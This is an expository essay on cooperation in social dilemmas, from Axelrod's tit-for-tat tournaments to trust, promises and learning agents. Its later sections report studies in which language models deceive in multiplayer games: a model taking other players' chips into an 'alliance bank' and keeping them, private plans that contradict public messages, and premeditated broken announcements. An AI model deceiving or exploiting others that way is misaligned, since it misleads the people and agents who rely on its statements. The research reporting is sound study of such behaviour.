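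In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Two players who always cooperated would thus score 600 points each over a game, and two who always defected would score 200. Tit for tat, which Rapoport submitted in four lines of Fortran, won with an average of 504 points per opponent. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, although the other entrants knew the first result.

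In a lecture that Kopelman reproduces, Rapoport explained that tit for tat had never beaten anyone. It defects only after the other player has, so it can't finish a match ahead, but it also can't finish more than one defection behind. The strategies designed to beat their opponents did beat some of them, but lost heavily when they met each other.

The scores from the first tournament, reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), support him. Tit for tat never finished more than 5 points behind an opponent. A program labelled FE outscored 12 of its opponents, more than any other program did, but averaged only 328 points. When FE played a similar program, JO, each scored 236 points, whereas two cooperators would have scored 600 each.

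### How far the tournament results reach

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues asked whether tit for tat would still have won under other rules. They divided the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated the calculation for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0% of these tournaments. T&C, originally second, won 30.0%, and S&R, originally sixth, won 24.8%. When they instead ranked programs by how many opponents each had outscored, tit for tat came last because it had outscored none.

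Counting victories over opponents is a strange measure of success in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player wants a high payoff and has no reason to mind if the other player does slightly better. T&C and S&R also owed their advantage in the finals largely to defecting at the end of the game. Their scores against tit for tat, 600 to 595, are exactly what a player gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. That works only if everyone knows when the game will end, and Axelrod had removed this knowledge in the second tournament by making the number of rounds random.

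Even so, tit for tat's victory depended on which other programs had entered. Against one program, by Graaskamp, tit for tat scored 597 and T&C only 310. Without that program, T&C would have finished more than 200 points ahead. Anatol Rapoport himself credited his victory mostly to two "kingmaker" programs that gave tit for tat many points. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a later tournament of 176 strategies in which tit for tat didn't win once in 50,000 repetitions. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) also finds that strategies with longer memories promote cooperation better than one-round-memory rules like tit for tat.

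The reanalysis still supports a more modest lesson, that programs tend to do well if they are not the first to defect. The eight such programs, which Axelrod called "nice", took the top eight places in the original tournament, and one or another of them won 99.7% of the reconstructed tournaments.

As early as 1974, before either tournament, Rapoport warned against turning tit-for-tat into a rule for life. He asked who would infer from its effectiveness "the advisability of guiding one's life by an eye-for-an-eye principle". He later drew a political lesson from the tournaments, that when two countries each seek safety in being stronger than the other, both become less safe. But that lesson is about the strategies that lost, and it doesn't recommend retaliation.

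### What changes in a group

All of Axelrod's games were between pairs. In a group, as Dawes pointed out, defecting in reply to a defector also hurts the cooperators. In the four-player public goods game where the organiser doubles the fund, a player who stops contributing gains half a unit per round. If a second player stops in reply, each of the other three loses half a unit, including the two who are still contributing.

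Retaliation also gets weaker as the group grows. With 100 players and the same doubling, a defector gains 0.98 units in a round, and one person who retaliates takes away only 0.02. Forty-nine people would have to withhold their contributions for a round to cancel the gain, and the remaining cooperators would lose as much as the defector. Anyone who sees only the total can't tell retaliators from free riders, and may stop contributing too.

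In a group, a player also has no single opponent to copy. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, note how hard it is to identify whom to reciprocate. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* contrasts public goods games with two-person experiments, where tit for tat and similar strategies often achieve high cooperation.

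### Threshold rules

A player can instead respond to the number of cooperators, by cooperating in the first round and afterwards only if at least *k* of the others cooperated in the previous round. With two players and *k* = 1, this is tit for tat. The political scientist Michael Taylor worked out in *The possibility of cooperation* (1987) when such rules are in equilibrium.

Suppose that ten players all use the rule with *k* = 9, so each requires all the others to cooperate. One defection then ends cooperation for good, and nobody gains by defecting if they care enough about future rounds. Now suppose that they all use *k* = 8, which would be more bearable in daily life because it tolerates one defection. If one player defects, each of the others still sees eight cooperators and keeps cooperating, so the defector can free-ride for ever. Cooperation among all ten is therefore no longer an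 equilibrium.

Some players can be lenient. Suppose five of the ten players are strict and cooperate only if all nine others cooperated in the previous round, while the other five are lenient and require only that at least five others did. After a single defection, the strict players stop cooperating in the next round. The lenient players then see fewer than five others cooperating and stop one round later. Taylor shows that such a mixture can be an equilibrium, provided that the defector loses enough from the delayed collapse.

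An equilibrium keeps cooperation going once everyone has adopted the rule, but people have to adopt it first. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, concluded in 1988 that widespread adoption becomes very unlikely in large groups. If 10% of a population use the strictest rule, the rest always defect, and groups form at random, a user of the rule has a 10% chance of being paired with another user. In groups of ten, the chance that all nine companions use it is one in a billion, so conditional cooperators almost always lose by cooperating in the first round and get no lasting cooperation in return.

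Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, argue that the earlier models were too pessimistic. Those models gave each pair of group members the same chance of being related but left out how family ties cluster. If two members share a gene by common descent, other members are more likely to have it too, so more groups contain enough cooperators for cooperation to start. Modest relatedness is then enough for a rule to evolve if it requires only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, though a rule that requires nearly everyone to cooperate still needs close relatives.

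The spread of cooperation also depends on the type of game. Schonmann and Boyd simulated groups of about 80 in a population that began with 10% cooperators, who kept cooperating if at least a fifth of their group did. After 1,100 generations, the cooperators' share had grown to 28% in a game where everyone received the full benefit once the threshold was reached. It had shrunk to 7% in a repeated public goods game, where the benefit rose gradually with the number of contributors.

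### How much the future has to matter

Under the strictest threshold rule, retaliation is permanent. Everyone contributes until somebody fails to, and nobody contributes after that. Players will accept this rule only if they care about later rounds. A *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that is worth δ² times as much, and so on. The factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the game will continue.

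In the public goods game with *n* players and multiplier *m*, a player who always contributes, along with everyone else, gets *m* in every round. The total value is

*m + δm + δ²m + … = m/(1 − δ)*.

A player who withholds keeps one unit and still gets a share of the other *n* − 1 contributions, so receives 1 + *m*(*n* − 1)/*n* in that round. After that nobody contributes and the player gets 1 per round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. Contributing is at least as good if

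*m/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + m(n − 1)/n + δ/(1 − δ)*.

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives

*δ ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))*.

Taylor's general condition for an n-person prisoner's dilemma gives the same result for these payoffs. The threat to stop contributing is also credible, because a player who contributes alone loses money.

With *m* = 2, the discount factor δ has to be at least 1/3 for 4 players, 0.44 for 10 and about 0.49 for 100. It never has to exceed 1/2, however large the group. If δ is the chance of another round, a δ of 1/2 means the game lasts two rounds on average. If the organiser raises *m* to keep each contributor's personal return at half a unit, the required δ is 1/(*n* − 1), which falls as the group grows and is about 0.01 for 100 players.

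Patience is therefore not the main obstacle to cooperation in large groups. But the calculation assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If players knew, they would all defect in that round, whatever had happened before. Nobody could then deter defection in the second-to-last round by threatening to retaliate in the last, so players would defect in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one. The calculation also assumes that every player can see whether all the others contributed, and that nobody makes a mistake.

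### Mistakes

A mistake already causes trouble between two players who both use tit for tat. If one defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* treats this as one of the strategy's main weaknesses. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player averages 2.5 points a round while they alternate, instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. A second accident can leave them both defecting. However rare the accidents are, over a long enough game the players average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose at random.

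In a large group, somebody is nearly always making a mistake. The table assumes that each player means to contribute but fails 1% of the time.

| Players | Rounds in which all contribute | Average wait for the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 50 rounds |
| 4 | 96% | 25 rounds |
| 10 | 90% | 10 rounds |
| 50 | 61% | 2.5 rounds |
| 100 | 37% | 1.6 rounds |

Under permanent retaliation, a group of 50 well-meaning people would usually stop cooperating for good within three rounds.

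The obvious remedy is to tolerate more missing contributions. If the 50 players carry on as long as no more than two are missing, cooperation survives a given round 98.6% of the time. A player who always withholds uses up one of the two allowed misses and lowers this to 91.4%, so free riding carries a risk that it didn't carry in Taylor's error-free game. But the free rider gains immediately, while the collapse may be many rounds away, so players must be much more patient to prefer contributing. With *m* = 2, they need a discount factor of about 0.94, up from 0.49 in the same group without mistakes.

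A group can also try to recover after a collapse. Pinheiro and colleagues considered every rule that depends only on how many group members contributed in the previous round, and let the more successful rules spread through a simulated population. *All-or-None* spread most widely. A player following this rule contributes if everyone or nobody contributed in the previous round, and otherwise withholds. After one accidental defection, everyone withholds for a round. Since nobody contributed in that round, everyone contributes in the next.

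All-or-None did well in groups of two to ten even when players acted contrary to their intentions 5% of the time, but those results come from a mild dilemma in which each contributed unit returned 0.85 units to the person who gave it. The rule also needs enough followers before it can beat unconditional defection, and it works less well in larger groups because one player's error makes everyone intend to defect in the next round. With 50 players and a 1% error rate, a round is unanimous about 61% of the time, so the players would all intend to contribute only that often. This is still much better than defecting permanently.

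### Too many equilibria

Permanent retaliation can support many outcomes besides full contribution. According to the *folk theorem*, so called because theorists knew it before anyone published it, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. In the public goods game, a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by keeping the unit.

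With four players and *m* = 2, as before, all four can contribute and get 2 each. Three can also contribute in every round while the fourth never does, which gives the contributors 1.5 each and the free rider 2.5. If each of the three will stop as soon as another one stops, none of them gains by defecting, provided the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, for any value of δ.

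Taylor examined these subgroups. With ten players and *m* = 2, any of the 386 groups of six or more can sustain contributions if its members are patient enough; a group of six needs a discount factor of at least 0.8. When only six contribute, they get 1.2 each and the four free riders get 2.2, more than the 2 that everyone would get if all ten contributed. Each player would therefore prefer to be a free rider and has a reason to announce early, and irrevocably, that they will never contribute. If five players do so, too few remain to form a workable group. Taylor compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve.

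*Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* states the general result in terms of contracts. Repetition makes possible any outcome that the players might have agreed on under enforceable contracts. It replaces the outside enforcer that coalition theory assumes, and cooperation becomes feasible in a society of any size. But the players still have to settle on one of the many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which, so they again face the bargaining problem of the earlier sections.

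The theorem also does not favour good outcomes over bad ones. Schonmann and Boyd note that conditional strategies can stabilise behaviour that harms everyone involved, such as a custom that people follow only because others would punish them for dropping it. Firms and pricing programs can use the same threats to keep prices high.

Evolution may not select a cooperative equilibrium either. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used models and an experiment to test whether repeated interaction explains human cooperation. They found that repeated interaction alone doesn't reliably support cooperation, because of a class of strategies they call ambiguous reciprocity, which earlier models had mostly left out.

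### What one player can enforce

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, no matter what the other player does. These are called *zero-determinant* strategies, after a step in the proof. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) extends them to groups of any size.

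The simplest example is a group version of tit for tat, *proportional tit for tat*. A player who uses it contributes with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who contributed in the previous round. Over a long game, this player contributes as often as the others do on average. Everyone receives the same share of the fund, so payoffs differ only in how much each player kept, and the player's average payoff equals the average of the others'. As in the two-player game, the strategy guarantees this equality but not cooperation. If the others never contribute, everyone gets a payoff of 1.

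Other zero-determinant strategies are extortionate, meaning the player gets a larger share of any gain from cooperation than the others do. A player with a generous strategy accepts less than the others whenever cooperation is incomplete. A single player has fewer options as the group grows, but several players can regain control by forming an alliance, even though the game starts without any agreements. An alliance of generous players raises the group's welfare, whereas an extortionate alliance does better than the rest of the group. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) cites evolutionary work in which large-scale cooperation could last only if players formed such alliances.

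### Punishing only the defector

If members of a group can fine a defector directly, they can punish the defector without hurting one another. Suppose anyone in the 100-player game can pay 0.5 units to take 1 unit from a defector. A single fine outweighs the defector's gain of 0.98, whereas retaliation needed 49 people. The only cooperator who loses anything is the one who pays for the fine.

That person has little reason to punish. If the fine makes the defector contribute again, each member gains 0.02 units per round, so the punisher needs 25 rounds to recover the 0.5 units given up. The other cooperators get the same benefit without punishing. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and a member who contributes but leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both.

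*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) begins from laboratory and field evidence that people nevertheless punish noncooperators, even in encounters that will not be repeated. Its theory relies on the fact that punishing becomes less of a disadvantage as defectors become rare, whereas contributing does not. In the 100-player game, a contributor ends every round one unit behind any defector who escapes a fine, however many defectors there are. A punisher gives up 5 units a round when there are ten defectors to fine, 0.5 when there is one and nothing when there are none. Once punishment has made defection rare, punishers are hardly worse off than other cooperators, so even a weak advantage for groups that contain them can keep them from dying out. The first punishers, who face many defectors, still need some other reason to punish.

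Players can also target rewards. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) models groups in which a contribution benefits only the other members. Its conditional cooperators help everyone in the group if they received help in the previous round, and otherwise help only members with a good reputation. This leads to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

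### Choosing partners

Exclusion is another way to single out a defector. In an experiment reported in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants played a prisoner's dilemma in each trial with a randomly chosen member of their group. New partners joined the group at the start of about 10% of trials, and each player could exclude the other from their group at the end of about 20%.

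Participants cooperated in 57% of trials, and in 70% they repeated their current partner's previous choice, as tit for tat would. In larger groups they cooperated slightly more but reciprocated slightly less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that cooperation fell in larger groups when a player's single choice affected the whole group. One likely reason for the difference is that these participants still played in pairs, so they could respond to one partner without affecting the others. The figures don't show how much of the cooperation came from the threat of exclusion. Taylor also objected to experiments with repeated games in general, because he thought they were too short for players to discount the future and usually paid too little to make them choose carefully. He trusted historical studies more.

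Partner choice can help cooperators even if nobody excludes anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an optional version of the game, in which a player can decline to play and take a payoff between those for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes argued in 1991 that people expect others to act as they would themselves, so cooperators accept more games than defectors, who expect defection and decline to play.

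An example shows how this can reverse defectors' usual advantage. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors lose 1 each. When a cooperator plays a defector, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector gets 3. If either player declines, both get 0. Suppose also that 70% of people are cooperators. If everyone has to play, cooperators average 0.8 and defectors 1.8. If cooperators instead accept 90% of games and defectors 30%, cooperators average 0.97 and defectors 0.54. A defector still does better than a cooperator in any particular game but plays far fewer of them.

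In an experiment published in 1993, Orbell and Dawes tested the effect of letting people decline to play. Participants who could decline earned more on average than those who had to play. Those who intended to cooperate gained from the option, and those who intended to defect generally lost. Participants who accepted games seemed to do so because they were themselves inclined to cooperate, and the researchers found no sign that they could judge an opponent's character.

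Both forms of partner choice require that people can do without each other. A fishing crew can replace a member who does too little work, and a member who distrusts the crew can fish alone. Neighbours who share a lake can't stop a polluter from benefiting from cleaner water, and they can't escape the damage by declining to take part.

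## Trust, promises and betrayal among several players

Neighbours who can neither exclude a polluter nor leave the lake can still promise each other to stop polluting. But if nobody can enforce the promise, each is still tempted to break it, as the two prisoners would be. In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rapoport wrote that such an agreement only shifts the dilemma to another level, where each has to decide whether to keep the agreement.

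### Trust and trustworthiness

Rapoport thought the prisoners could escape their dilemma only if each was both trustworthy and trusting. A trustworthy person keeps an agreement even when he would gain by breaking it, and a trusting person assumes the other will keep it too. Two trustworthy men who suspect each other will both confess, each in what Rapoport called "self defence". If they are also trusting, they don't need an agreement, because each can count on the other to do what is best for both.

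Some numbers show why honesty isn't enough. Suppose that betraying a partner who stayed silent would trouble a prisoner as much as three extra years in prison, but that he would feel no guilt towards a partner who had confessed. Confessing then costs him the equivalent of three years either way. If *p* is the chance that his partner keeps the agreement, staying silent costs him an average of

*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* years.

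He will therefore stay silent only if *p* is at least one half. If he trusts his partner less than that, he will confess, and anyone who sees only the confession cannot tell him from a cheat.

In 1963 Rapoport published a paper on using formal games to study behaviour that comes from trust and suspicion. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is hard to interpret, because people may defect either to exploit a cooperator or to avoid being exploited, motives that the psychologist Clyde Coombs called greed and fear. An experimenter can separate them by using a game in which nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. People who still refuse to cooperate are more likely to be afraid than greedy.

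An economist might object that trust is only a belief about incentives. Customers trust a shopkeeper who wants them to come back, and a player can trust an opponent who fears retaliation under tit for tat. On this view, someone who keeps a promise without any such incentive has made a mistake. Dawes considers a similar possibility, that people are altruistic only to win future favours. He replies that this motive would move few people in most social dilemmas, where they choose privately and never deal with most of the others affected.

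People nevertheless cooperate in single, anonymous dilemmas, where every outside incentive favours defection. Three studies Dawes reviewed found that people who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. Someone who cared only about money would have no reason to respond to that expectation by cooperating. The correlation doesn't prove that trust causes cooperation, though, because cooperators may assume that other people are like themselves.

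The economist could still count guilt as an incentive, as the calculation above does, and Dawes considers it beside the point whether behaviour that comes from such feelings is "ultimately selfish". Separating guilt from other incentives is still useful in practice, because guilt can deter a cheat even when nobody would find out, unlike a fine or the loss of a customer.

### What more players add

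Two prisoners can promise each other silence without wronging anyone else in the game. In the three-person majority game, any pair that agrees to share the winnings does so at the third player's expense. If player 2 has an understanding with player 1 and then promises to join player 3, player 2 must betray one of them. Player 3 gains if player 2 deserts player 1, but also learns that player 2's promises are unreliable.

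Blame is also harder to assign. Suppose five people promise to contribute to a fund and can see only the total. If one contribution is missing, each person who kept the promise has four suspects, three of them innocent. Dawes reports that participants in one of his experiments were very poor at predicting which members of their group would cooperate. Three other experiments found more cooperation when choices were public, although the differences were not striking.

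A single suspect can also undo a group in which nobody has a reason to cheat. In the *weakest-link* game, the result depends on whoever makes the least effort. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used a version with five players, who each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive

3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 5, each player gets 5, and anyone who chose less would get less. But if one player chooses 0, each of the others loses 10. Suppose the others will choose either 5 or 0, and let *q* be the chance that all of them choose 5. Choosing 5 is then worth 15*q* − 10 on average, so it beats choosing 0 only if *q* is more than two thirds.

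To justify making an effort, a player needs to be 67% confident in the partner in a pair, about 90% confident in each of the others in a group of five, and about 95% in a group of nine. A player who is certain of three people but only 60% sure of the fourth does better by making no effort. Greed plays no part in this game, so it comes close to measuring trust alone.

### Talking before the choice

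If everyone cared only about money, discussion before a one-round dilemma would achieve nothing, because people who meant to defect would promise to cooperate anyway. An experiment that Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee published in 1977 had a very different result. Groups of eight played once for real money. Each member received $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, and a player always got $8 more by defecting than by cooperating.

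| Before choosing | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| No communication | 30% |
| Ten minutes of talk on an unrelated topic | 32% |
| Discussion of the dilemma | 72% |
| Discussion, then a public commitment from each member | 71% |

Getting acquainted for ten minutes made almost no difference to cooperation, while discussing the dilemma more than doubled it. Adding a round of promises to the discussion did not increase cooperation further. Every participant promised to cooperate, so the promises couldn't help anyone identify the defectors. Dawes considers such a promise the only reasonable thing to say, whatever one intends. The experimenters had also required the promises, and a promise offered freely might have more effect.

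Even at 72% cooperation, trusting the group was risky. Under the stated payoffs, if six of the eight cooperated, each cooperator would lose 50 cents and each defector would make $9. Some participants became tearful, and some asked to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them. In a trial run with public choices, the three defectors stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone. The researchers decided not to use groups whose members already knew each other, because the game might harm their relationships.

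In two experiments, Phillip Bonacich let groups of five talk and found cooperation rates of 93% and 94%. One game in the second experiment resembled the weakest-link game because a single defector could take as much as $9 and leave the cooperators with nothing. Players were taped jokingly threatening to push a defector down the stairs or take them to small claims court. Because all the groups could talk, the experiments don't show how much talking contributed to cooperation. If each person independently cooperated 94% of the time, about one in four groups of five would still contain a defector.

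In most of the other experiments in the review, people cooperated more when they could talk. In Caldwell's experiment, where participants played for points, talking had no significant effect unless they could also penalise defectors. Dawes concluded that people need to understand the dilemma well enough to think about more than their payoffs, and need some reason to believe others won't defect. The sermon described earlier raised cooperation about as much as a discussion did, which suggests that promises weren't essential. Dawes called all these experiments "lousy simulations" of the largest dilemmas, because millions of people can't meet to discuss what to do.

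### So Long Sucker

Everyone in those groups could gain if the others kept their word. In So Long Sucker, only one of the four players can win. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented the game in 1950, and Rapoport's 1970 book offers it as an experiment for readers to try. De Carufel and Jerade (2024), in *So Long Sucker*, set out the rules:

- Each player starts with the same number of chips in their own colour, seven in the original version.
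- On each turn, a player puts a chip on an empty space or an existing pile and then chooses who moves next. The choice can't be anyone whose colour is in that pile. If the pile contains every colour, the turn goes to the player whose highest chip lies lowest.
- When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player of that colour captures the pile, discards at least one chip from it and moves next.
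- Players can use, discard or give away captured chips of other colours.
- A player who has to move but has no chips is out, unless somebody donates one. The last player left wins.
- Players can make deals about the game in front of the others, and they can break them at any time.

Suppose Red puts a red chip on a pile and hopes to capture the pile by playing another red chip on top. Unless all four colours are in the pile, the next turn must go to someone else, who can cover the red chip. Red can be sure of the capture only if another player agrees to help.

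De Carufel and Jerade give an example in which Yellow is about to move but is running out of chips. Red proposes that Yellow play a blue chip on an empty space and pass the turn to Red. Red would then capture a different pile and give Yellow the yellow chip in it. Yellow has to act first, and the rules allow Red to keep the chip after capturing the pile.

Even a loyal alliance has to end, because two allies who eliminate everyone else must then try to eliminate each other. De Carufel and Jerade analyse this endgame and show how one player can force a win from certain positions without donations from anyone. A player who expects to lose that contest has a reason to change sides while a third player can still help. The ally may foresee this and change sides earlier.

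However, an alliance can be worth joining even if betrayal is certain. In a variant called Hofstra's version, the first player eliminated scores 1 point, the next 2, the next 3 and the winner 4. A weak player can then gain two points from an alliance that lasts until only the allies remain, even if the ally then wins. If only winning counts, that player gains nothing from second place.

### Language models at the same game

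In January 2026, a developer published the results of 162 games of So Long Sucker between language models, comprising 15,736 decisions. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. When players started with three chips, games lasted about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67% of them and Gemini 9%. With seven chips, games lasted about 54 turns, and Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%.

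Gemini often persuaded other players to hand over their chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then declared the bank closed. The models could write private notes, and in 107 cases a model's notes contradicted its public messages. The developer concluded that short tests underestimate how well a model can deceive.

The win rates may have reversed partly for a simpler reason, that Gemini followed the board better. A longer game has more chips and piles to track, and someone who played against the models reported that Kimi K2 was confused about who held what. Kimi and Qwen won none of the longest games, so Gemini's opposition was weak.

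In 16 of the games, four copies of Gemini played each other. The alliance bank disappeared, and the copies proposed taking turns in a fixed rotation. The developer inferred that Gemini exploits weaker players but cooperates with its equals. Each copy won about 25% of the games, which doesn't show that they played fairly, because four copies of one model will average exactly 25% however they treat each other. This was one informal study with few models, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring how deceptive language models are.

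### Announced intentions

Shi and colleagues compared what language-model agents planned, announced and did. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intentions one after another, and each chose an action privately. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted each of the others, from 1 to 5, and saw their own ratings again before the next round.

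The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. When all five agents ran the same model, they broke these percentages of their announcements:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
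| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

In the El Farol game, going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half the players go. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner does better with the expensive dish whatever the others order.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest, so a model's rate in one game is a poor guide to its rate in another. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the lower figure is Claude's and the higher is Llama's.

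An agent can break its announcement without betraying the others. In the diner's dilemma, GPT and Llama agents broke their announcements at almost the same rate, but GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each, while Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, 98% of Llama agents and 60% of Claude agents said they would volunteer, but none of them did, so every agent received the worst payoff, −5.

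Agents can become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the public goods game, each player earned 5 if nobody contributed and 7.5 if everyone contributed fully. GPT agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and only 5% in the last, but by then they were earning 5.03, barely more than if nobody had contributed. The share that Claude agents broke fell from 100% to 8%, but they also cooperated more, and their average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07.

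In the weakest-link game, Claude agents always did what they announced and earned the maximum of 5 in every round. Llama agents averaged 2.44 and GPT agents only 0.62, although neither had anything to gain by letting the others down.

Shi and colleagues called a broken announcement *premeditated* if the agent had planned to say one thing and do another, and then did so. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the broken ones were premeditated. Fewer than half were premeditated in four of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken announcements, including GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, at only 4.5%. The researchers caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice.

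In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study of nine models in single-round games, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents broke promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without expressing any awareness of it. The promises came from the experimenters rather than the agents, which could help explain why the agents didn't treat them as commitments.

### Groups that mix models

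Groups with more than one model had clear winners and losers in the diner's dilemma. One Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as *cheap talk*, statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. This would mean that Llama agents order the cheap dish because the others have promised to do the same. But when Llama agents played each other, they ordered the cheap dish even though they had all announced the expensive one, so they can't have treated every announcement as a commitment. The published figures also show two Llama agents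 doing much better than the three GPT agents in their group, which we wouldn't expect if the explanation were right. When two Llama agents were grouped with Claude agents, the Llama agents still did worse, as expected.

When GPT and Claude played together, both announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and the average trust rating had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, but they still earned 2 each. Being trustworthy about their orders didn't resolve the dilemma, because they hadn't agreed to cooperate.

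### Deception without false promises

Agents in these games had to announce something in every round, and they had instructions to plan their words separately from their actions and to maximise their own outcome. This design might encourage the false promises the test is meant to measure.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined this possibility by simulating GPT-5.4 agents that gathered resources for a settlement. The agents had goals written as a story and could send any messages they liked, or none. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The researchers classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were aligned, 21.65% when they were competitive and 19.31% when they were mixed.

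Agents with shared goals deceived each other most, partly because competitive agents talked less and hoarded resources, so they had fewer messages in which to deceive anyone. When the researchers counted deception per opportunity instead of per message, the gap between aligned and competitive agents grew from 0.65 standard deviations to 2.22. Outright fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down.

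Among aligned agents, rounds with impulsive deception outnumbered rounds with premeditated deception by about four to one, while among competitive agents the ratio was reversed. Yet between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold information. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents who can stay silent have less need to make false promises, and that checking only their messages will miss much of their planned deception.

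The conclusion depends on counting silence as deception. A diner who announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one has broken a promise, but a settler who doesn't mention a store of food may not have promised anything. Some false messages between agents with the same goals could also have been mistakes, which might be hard for a classifier to distinguish from impulsive lies.

A similar difficulty affects *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), which compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do with what they did on the next turn. The agents' statements were dishonest 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. Most of the increase came from agents who announced an attack on one target and then attacked another. Some of these agents may have changed their minds, since they announced their targets a turn in advance.

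The settlement study changed the model, the game and the instructions as well as the rules for talking, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from letting agents stay silent. The results still give good reason not to treat rates from the announcement games as forecasts for other settings. An experimenter could test the effect of silence directly by rerunning the diner's dilemma with the same model and letting agents decline to make an announcement.

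## What happens when the players are learning programs

The language models in the diner's dilemma had finished their training before the game began. Other programs learn from the game itself, starting with random choices and repeating those that bring more reward. If each program learns only from its own reward, the group tends to fall into the same social traps as people.

### Why several learners are harder than one

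In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its *policy* to collect more reward over time. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. Some agents estimate the future reward from each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Others change the policy directly, a little at a time, in the direction that raises the reward, called the *gradient*. Both kinds also need to try some actions at random, because otherwise they can't discover better ones.

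When several agents learn together, each one's environment includes the others, and they change as they learn, so an action that worked well yesterday may work badly today. A robot learning to walk by itself doesn't have this problem, because the floor stays the same. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that standard methods assume an unchanging environment and often fail when it changes. The simplest approach, *independent learning*, ignores the changes in the other agents and treats them as part of the environment.

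### Gradient learners in the public goods game

Suppose each of *n* players can contribute any fraction *xᵢ* of one unit, and the organiser multiplies the fund by *m* as before. Player *i* receives

*1 − xᵢ + (m/n)(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)*.

Each extra unit a player contributes changes this payoff by *m/n* − 1. In a dilemma *m* is less than *n*, so the change is negative whatever the others do. An independent learner that follows the gradient therefore contributes less and less until it contributes nothing.

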